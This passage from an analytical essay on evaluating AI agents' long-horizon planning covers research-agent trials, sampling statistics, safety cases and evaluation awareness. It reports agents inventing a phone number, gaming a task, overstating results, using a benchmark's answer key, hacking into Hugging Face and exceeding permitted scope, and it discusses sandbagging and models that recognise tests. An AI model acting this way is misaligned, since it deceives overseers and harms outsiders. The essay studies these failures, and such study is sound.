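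The agents also aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, on social networks built for them. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on one such site. GPT-5.4 repeatedly searched the Village's history, a new kind of busywork. The most basic part of planning is choosing actions because they lead to the goal, and a comment that only other agents will read is unlikely to bring in a donation. The agents may have promoted to each other because they had trouble reaching people at all. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten followers on Twitter, and Gemini 3.1 found that its posts for two discussion sites didn't pass as human writing.

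A simulated fundraiser could test this more precisely. CEO-Bench measured how much of its advertising budget an agent spent on the best channel for each group of customers, and a tester could similarly measure the share of messages an agent sent to possible donors. Using the same simulated donors in every run would prevent a better model from looking worse because the public had lost interest. But the designer would have to think to include other agents that would take up any amount of the agent's time without ever donating.

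Memory problems have continued too. Gemini 3.1 noticed that agents were talking to themselves in circles and wrote down which discussions to avoid. When it later compressed its memory, this sensible note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". The Village still produces such records, and AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers* lists grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people who analyze them.

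### Answering an unpublished research question

Planning matters more in research, because nobody knows in advance which approach will work or how much evidence will be enough. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent can't find the authors' results online or remember them from training, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

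Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw on two questions, and its task was to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data that differs from the data it was built for. For each question, the model had six days, $3,000 for model fees, GPU credits and full web access.

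The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the trial, nine of 11 collaborators who answered a survey expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors gave the persona paper 2 points out of 6 and the tables paper 1, both clear rejections. These authors had liked the agents' first hypotheses, which resembled their own early ideas, so most of the problems arose between the first hypotheses and the finished papers.

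Normal Tech reports that the team spent over a hundred hours analyzing the logs. Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures, and the most relevant to planning is poor backtracking, where backtracking means abandoning a line of action and returning to an earlier choice. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It concluded that no such detector could work and wrote a paper about that, without looking for a seventh approach or giving any of the six a better test. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "proof by example", because a few failed attempts can't establish that every other attempt would fail.

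The agent on the persona question had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents could have started again using subagents that knew nothing of the failed attempts, and they regularly used subagents for other purposes. However, the instructions required a paper and didn't allow an agent to report that it had failed, which may have pushed the agent working on tables towards a negative result.

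The agents also misjudged the standard for publishable research. They relied on small artificial datasets or hand-picked examples and treated the results as much stronger than they were. An AI reviewer read their drafts over about fifteen rounds of revision and never accepted one, but the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. The reviewer's criticisms overlapped with those the human experts made later, so the agents had the information they needed, but they gave serious objections about the data no more weight than minor ones.

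Kirgis et al.'s collaborators disagree about whether this was a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. It's also unclear how much an agent should trust the AI reviewer. Both papers were bad, so the reviewer's rejections don't show whether it would recognize a good one.

Poor resource awareness is easier to document. One agent used just over a third of its model budget and the other about 40%, although they could check their spending at any time. One declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected it again. When the team repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the agent made the opposite mistake. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left before the deadline. Most of the money went to testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the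 paper. In all three runs, the agent failed to match its spending to the work that remained.

The fifth failure was instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following instructions it had acknowledged. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review. The agents also ignored rules about how long to explore, and only one of them used a paid credit for the strongest reviewing tool. Kirgis and colleagues think that instructions got lost when the scaffold compressed the agents' history. A software bug made this worse by forcing 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, but the run with fewer restarts went wrong in much the same way.

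The grading has weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But taste and prior beliefs can't explain an extra page or an unspent budget. The lack of a human comparison is a bigger weakness. The original authors took months, and a capable team starting from scratch might also fail to write a publishable paper in six days, though it would probably use the time it had. The models are also no longer the strongest available, so current ones may do better.

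These two projects come closest to what premise 5 describes. The agents decided what to test, how to test it and when to stop. The little help they received included a deadline extension and a request to make the papers more readable. Yet structured tests had already found some of the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues point to PostTrainBench, in which agents train a small language model within a time limit and a program scores the result. GPT-5.5 kept stopping before the time was up, and testers had to prompt it to continue. A program could also have detected the tenth page.

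A structured test also found poor use of feedback. EBR-bench has models repeatedly play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game that mixes strategy and tactics over a long period. Epoch AI chose a fairly obscure game so that models would be unlikely to know it from training. Models could keep notes on what they had learned, but according to Kirgis and colleagues they didn't improve even after 30 attempts. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) likewise reports little evidence of learning from experience. By contrast, it took people who knew the subject to see that the agents in the open-ended trials had rejected good ideas on flimsy evidence.

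### Research with a numerical score

A trial that Epoch AI described in October 2026, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, is evidence against the idea that the agents failed mainly because they had no clear measure of progress. Two models had a numerical score to guide them as they tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

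Fable 5's result is hard to interpret because Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their trial for this reason. But the AI company Prime Intellect also found little invention in a scored research task where agents couldn't look up existing ideas online. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the best solutions combined ingredients similar to those in published work. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they interpreted noisy results. A scored task therefore lets researchers compare models on decisions that matter a great deal when planning research. The two rejected papers didn't allow this comparison because both came from a single model.

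The score also made exaggeration easy to detect. Anyone could compare the reports from Epoch AI's trial with the measured improvement and see that both models had overstated their results. Kirgis and colleagues found no such misrepresentation in their agents' final papers, but they had to review the agents' logs and code to establish this. But a figure of 15% doesn't show whether the agent gave up too early, used its budget badly or never had a good idea, so someone still has to read the logs to find out.

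Two newer models did better on Epoch AI's task without fully solving it, but they had already been exposed to the human method. Their improvement may therefore reflect that exposure more than their ability to plan research. Shadow evaluations will have the same problem, and one of the two papers that Kirgis and colleagues used is already public.

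## Human help, single runs and changing conditions

Most of the evidence about planning from open-ended trials comes from one or two runs of an agent that had human help, in a setting that nobody can recreate. It is therefore fair to question how much of the planning was the agent's own and whether it would happen again. Kapoor and colleagues accept that these limitations can't be fully overcome, but argue that the trials are still worth running.

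### Which help takes over the planning

The owner of the delivery service can help the agent in four ways. Before the month begins, she can set up its accounts and write its instructions. During the month, she can get it past an incidental obstacle, such as a login screen that blocks software. She can correct a mistake by pointing out that two vans are heading for the same street. Or she can choose the next step by telling the agent to drop the evening slots and look after its largest customer.

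An owner who chooses the agent's next step clearly replaces its planning, which she doesn't do by getting it past a login screen. If she corrects a mistake, she takes over part of the planning, because she has noticed a problem with the plan that the agent should have noticed itself. She takes over less if she only says that something is wrong with the routes than if she also supplies a better route.

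Setup ends before the run starts, but it can still contain much of the plan. In one project that Kapoor and colleagues describe, an engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular framework for making websites, for about $1,100. Later analyses stressed that the result relied heavily on tests and infrastructure that people had already built. A thorough set of tests is close to a to-do list, since the agent can work on whichever test still fails.

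Human help during a run can greatly affect the result. Kapoor and colleagues recount an experiment in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators had two coding agents try to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when they worked alone, producing solutions that gamed the task. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and the network solved multi-step computations that it had never seen in training. Claude Code could evidently do the engineering, but how much of the planning it did depends on whether its guides pointed out false results or told it which method to try.

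Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording when, why and how people step in. To judge planning, a reader also needs to know what the agent was about to do, whether it asked for help, and the exact words it received. Counting interventions is a poor summary because one sentence telling the agent which strategy to use matters more than five approved logins. Classifying interventions also requires judgment. In the App Store trial, the team classed a crash of the OpenClaw scaffold as an infrastructure fault, but under the wider definition of an agent, the scaffold is part of what they were testing.

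Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their warning against unnecessary requests for help may have encouraged the agent to invent a phone number. The number of interventions can therefore be low because an agent guesses when it should ask.

### What a few runs support

Suppose the agent runs the delivery service for one month and makes a profit. If its true success rate were below 5%, a success in a single run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians therefore put the 95% lower bound on the success rate at 5%. For n successes in n independent runs, the bound is the value of p that solves

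pⁿ = 0.05

Ten successes in ten runs give a 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate of 0.05^(1/10), or about 74%. Supporting a claim of at least 90% reliability at the same confidence level takes 29 consecutive successes, and a claim of at least 99% takes 299. At about $1,000 a run, as in the App Store trial, those would cost about $29,000 and $299,000.

People often confuse three claims: that an agent can do a task, that it does the task reliably, and that it cannot do the task. One success is enough to establish the first claim, provided the success was real and the agent achieved it without help, but it is weak evidence of reliability. The claim that the agent cannot do the task is the hardest to support with a few runs. Ten failures out of ten are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, and it takes 299 straight failures to put the rate below 1%. An agent with a 1% success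 rate still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, which may be enough for someone who wants to misuse it.

Kapoor and colleagues defend small samples because they want to know what agents can do under favorable conditions. Such abilities may soon be widespread, so an early warning is useful even if it rests on one success. This is a good defense only of claims about what agents can do under those conditions. Kapoor and colleagues accept that a single success may be weak evidence about a typical attempt, and they recommend reporting success rates for a given budget, or the chance of at least one success in a stated number of attempts.

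Comparing agents is even harder. If one agent succeeds 80% of the time and another 40%, and each gets one run, there is a 48% chance (0.8 × 0.6) that only the better agent succeeds. There is an 8% chance that only the worse one succeeds and a 44% chance that they tie. The comparison therefore fails to identify the better agent 52% of the time, even though that agent is twice as likely to succeed.

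Structured tests have a similar problem when they include few long tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. More long tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Small samples are largely a problem with long tasks, in both structured tests and open-ended deployment.

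### Missing runs, found answers and unread logs

The lower bounds also assume that people report every run. If 20 teams each try a task once and agents succeed at it 5% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one team gets a success to report. A reader who sees only that success would put the lower bound at 5%, while one who knew that exactly one of the 20 teams had succeeded would put it at about 0.3%. Kapoor and colleagues note that write-ups of open-ended trials often come only from the people who ran them, with little independent checking. Teams could prevent much of this selective reporting by announcing in advance how many runs they will do.

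An agent with internet access may also look up the answer, as METR found with software tasks. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp, a benchmark for web research. The model guessed the benchmark from its oddly specific questions, then found the answer key and used it. Testers can check the log for signs of BrowseComp's answer key, but in an open-ended trial the agent might borrow from any published account of a similar project, which would be harder to detect.

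Such material accumulates, so the same trial may be easier a year later. Other changes can make it harder. Apple's reviews seem to have slowed, perhaps because coding agents have led to more submissions, and the public was less interested in the AI Village's second fundraiser. Running old and new models at the same time avoids much of this problem, although two agents raising money from the same donors may get in each other's way.

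Long logs are also hard to check. Kapoor and colleagues say that the record of one long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens. Automated readers are faster, but they miss things, and the invented phone number came to light only in a later round of review. A published analysis that reports no errors is therefore weak evidence that the agent made none. Publishing the logs, as Kapoor and colleagues did, lets others keep looking for errors.

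### Showing that a model cannot carry out a plan

Safety decisions sometimes depend on the claim that a model cannot do something, which is the kind of claim that a few runs support least. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out one for cyberattacks that relies on inability, meaning that the model could not do serious harm even without safeguards. The argument starts from a way harm could happen and identifies proxy tasks, which can be tested and require similar skills. If the model fails these tasks, and they represent the real ones well, the developer can argue that it would fail at the real ones too.

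*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) treats a lack of strategic planning as possible indirect evidence that a model could not manipulate people. This is useful to testers because a realistic direct test of manipulation needs human participants. Failures in open-ended trials may then look reassuring, since an agent that abandons a research project after 14 hours seems unlikely to carry out a long and dangerous scheme.

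But Goemans and colleagues write that a model might also fail because its testers didn't try hard enough to draw out its abilities, or because it underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 the group thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could sandbag.

Weak elicitation can make a model look less capable than it is. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions. The same model scored 99.9% with a scaffold that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Much of the shortfall came from the standard setup discarding that reasoning between moves, but someone who had seen only the lower score might have inferred that the model had a limited ability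 to work towards a goal over many moves.

Goemans and colleagues therefore want a record of the elicitation as well as the result. For the most demanding cases, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and scaffold, and fine-tune the model (train it further on relevant examples), until the failures no longer look accidental and more effort brings little gain. Independent reviewers should then read the report and the transcripts. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds that the model must remain incapable as it learns or as people modify it during deployment. A month-long trial can hardly meet these standards, because each round of improvement would take another month and few people have records of successful month-long runs to train a model on.

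If an agent fails even when people remove every obstacle, correct its mistakes and suggest the next step, that is stronger evidence that it can't plan than if it had failed alone. Success with that much help is weaker evidence of its own planning ability. A developer who wants to show that a model can't carry out a long plan unaided should therefore report how it did with generous help.

### Models that recognize a test

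Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, and the frontier models did well above chance. The four open-source models scored about 0.78 to 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one.

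A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that examined a model's internal representations. Anthropic found signs of this recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

The evidence on whether recognizing a test changes a model's behavior is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In another experiment, on open-weight reasoning models, the effects on their answers were small at most. Recognizing a test can also lower a model's score without any intent to deceive. This may have happened when Claude Fable 5.2 treated the simulated vending machine as an exam full of traps.

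Vishwarupe and colleagues work out which claims still hold if a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. A claim that the model can do something still holds, at least for the conditions of the test. A claim about how often it does so becomes weaker, and a claim that the rate is below some limit may be false. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the developer's limit is 10%. If recognizing the tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%. The same arithmetic would apply to a model that completed a dangerous plan in 5% of tests because it was holding back. Averaging over more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal the difference.

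Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that it was being evaluated. They argue that hiding an evaluation from capable models is increasingly futile, and that an agent that succeeds has shown the ability whether or not it knew about the test. This reasoning is sound for the App Store test, where the agent had to get a real app past real reviewers. It doesn't apply to failures, or to cases like BrowseComp, where recognizing the test made a shortcut possible.

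Real work has the advantage of giving an agent fewer signs that it is being tested. This advantage may not last, since future agents could read published descriptions of the trials. An outside evaluator has already declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

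### When the structured tests run out

If a model scores almost 100% on a test, the result can't support a claim that the model lacks the ability being tested, or show how far that ability extends. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would at first argue that their systems were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, and would later have to argue that such abilities would not lead to unacceptable harm.

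Developers sometimes add safeguards before they have proof of danger. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes how OpenAI released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with extra safeguards because it couldn't rule out that they would help people create biological weapons. By November 2026, OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, its first publicly released model with that rating. The system card also reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

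Other evidence is then needed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehavior from simulations of the company's internal Codex traffic, as well as tests by outside evaluators. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on private test suites, internal monitoring for signs of faster research and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

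In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an outside evaluator, deeper access than outsiders had before, covering their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR later spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's claim that its models had not yet doubled the pace of its research progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

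The two figures can both be right, because faster work by individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. But neither measures whether a model can plan and finish a research project alone. Human researchers still controlled the work, and much of the gain came from using models as assistants. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate of how much AI contributed, so the public has to trust METR's judgment on the causes.

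The UK AI Security Institute instead built a harder structured test, spending five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 full attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes in 12 attempts give a 95% lower bound of 78% on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate, a reliability claim that a single open-ended trial can't support.

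That bound applies only under the test's conditions. The test had no active defenders, and a technical error gave the models extra access at the start. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* notes that the institute also stressed that the results show the models' minimum abilities.

### Risks to outsiders

An open-ended trial involves people who never agreed to take part. Agents in the AI Village, for example, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. This problem is hard to avoid because giving an agent more freedom makes a trial of unaided planning more informative but also lets the agent do more damage before anyone notices. Kapoor and colleagues recommend having a second agent monitor the first in real time. If the monitor stops a harmful action, however, evaluators have to log this as an intervention.

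Keeping an agent in a structured test doesn't guarantee safety either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI used the incident to design a repeatable test of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a large improvement under test conditions, but evaluation awareness makes the 0% weaker evidence of how the model behaves in deployment.

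### Opening one condition at a time

Testers can compare other conditions the same way they compare a clear goal with a vague one. They could simulate a month of the delivery service, keeping the orders, vans, budget and grading the same in every version and changing one condition at a time.

| Version | Goal | World | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | stated in full | stable | owner answers questions |
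| Open goal | cost of lateness left out | stable | owner answers questions |
| Changing world | stated in full | a bridge closes and a driver falls ill | owner answers questions |
| No help | stated in full | stable | nobody answers |

The grading uses the same penalty for lateness throughout, even when the instructions leave it out. In the open-goal version, the agent can learn the penalty by asking, so anyone reading the log will be able to see whether it noticed the omission. If nobody could answer, a low score might only mean that the agent guessed the penalty wrong.

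The simulated owner should supply facts and preferences but never choose the next step. Another version in which she does choose it would show how much the agent's own choices lower its performance. Testers should also test the agent in a changing world without help, because an owner who answers questions about the closed bridge may hide the agent's difficulty in planning around it. They could study evaluation awareness by removing signs of a test one at a time and checking whether behavior changes, as Vishwarupe and colleagues propose.

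Each version needs repeated runs. With 20 runs per version, a fall from 80% to 50% success is about twice its standard error, so testers would detect a drop of that size only about half the time. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% equally often would take about 150 runs of each version. Using the same random events in matching runs would reduce the noise. All this is practical in a simulation, but not in a real business if each run takes a month.

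The UK AI Security Institute is planning this kind of separation for the next version of Zero Energy, which Fakti.bg reports should test what a model can do from outside the network separately from what it can do after gaining access. Testers would then control whether models get the extra access that the error gave them.

Testers would still need real deployments to find conditions that the simulation leaves out. If an agent does well in every simulated version and then badly in several real months, testers may find a missing condition in the logs, such as customers who lie about having been at home. They can then run the simulated month with and without such customers to check whether they caused the failures.
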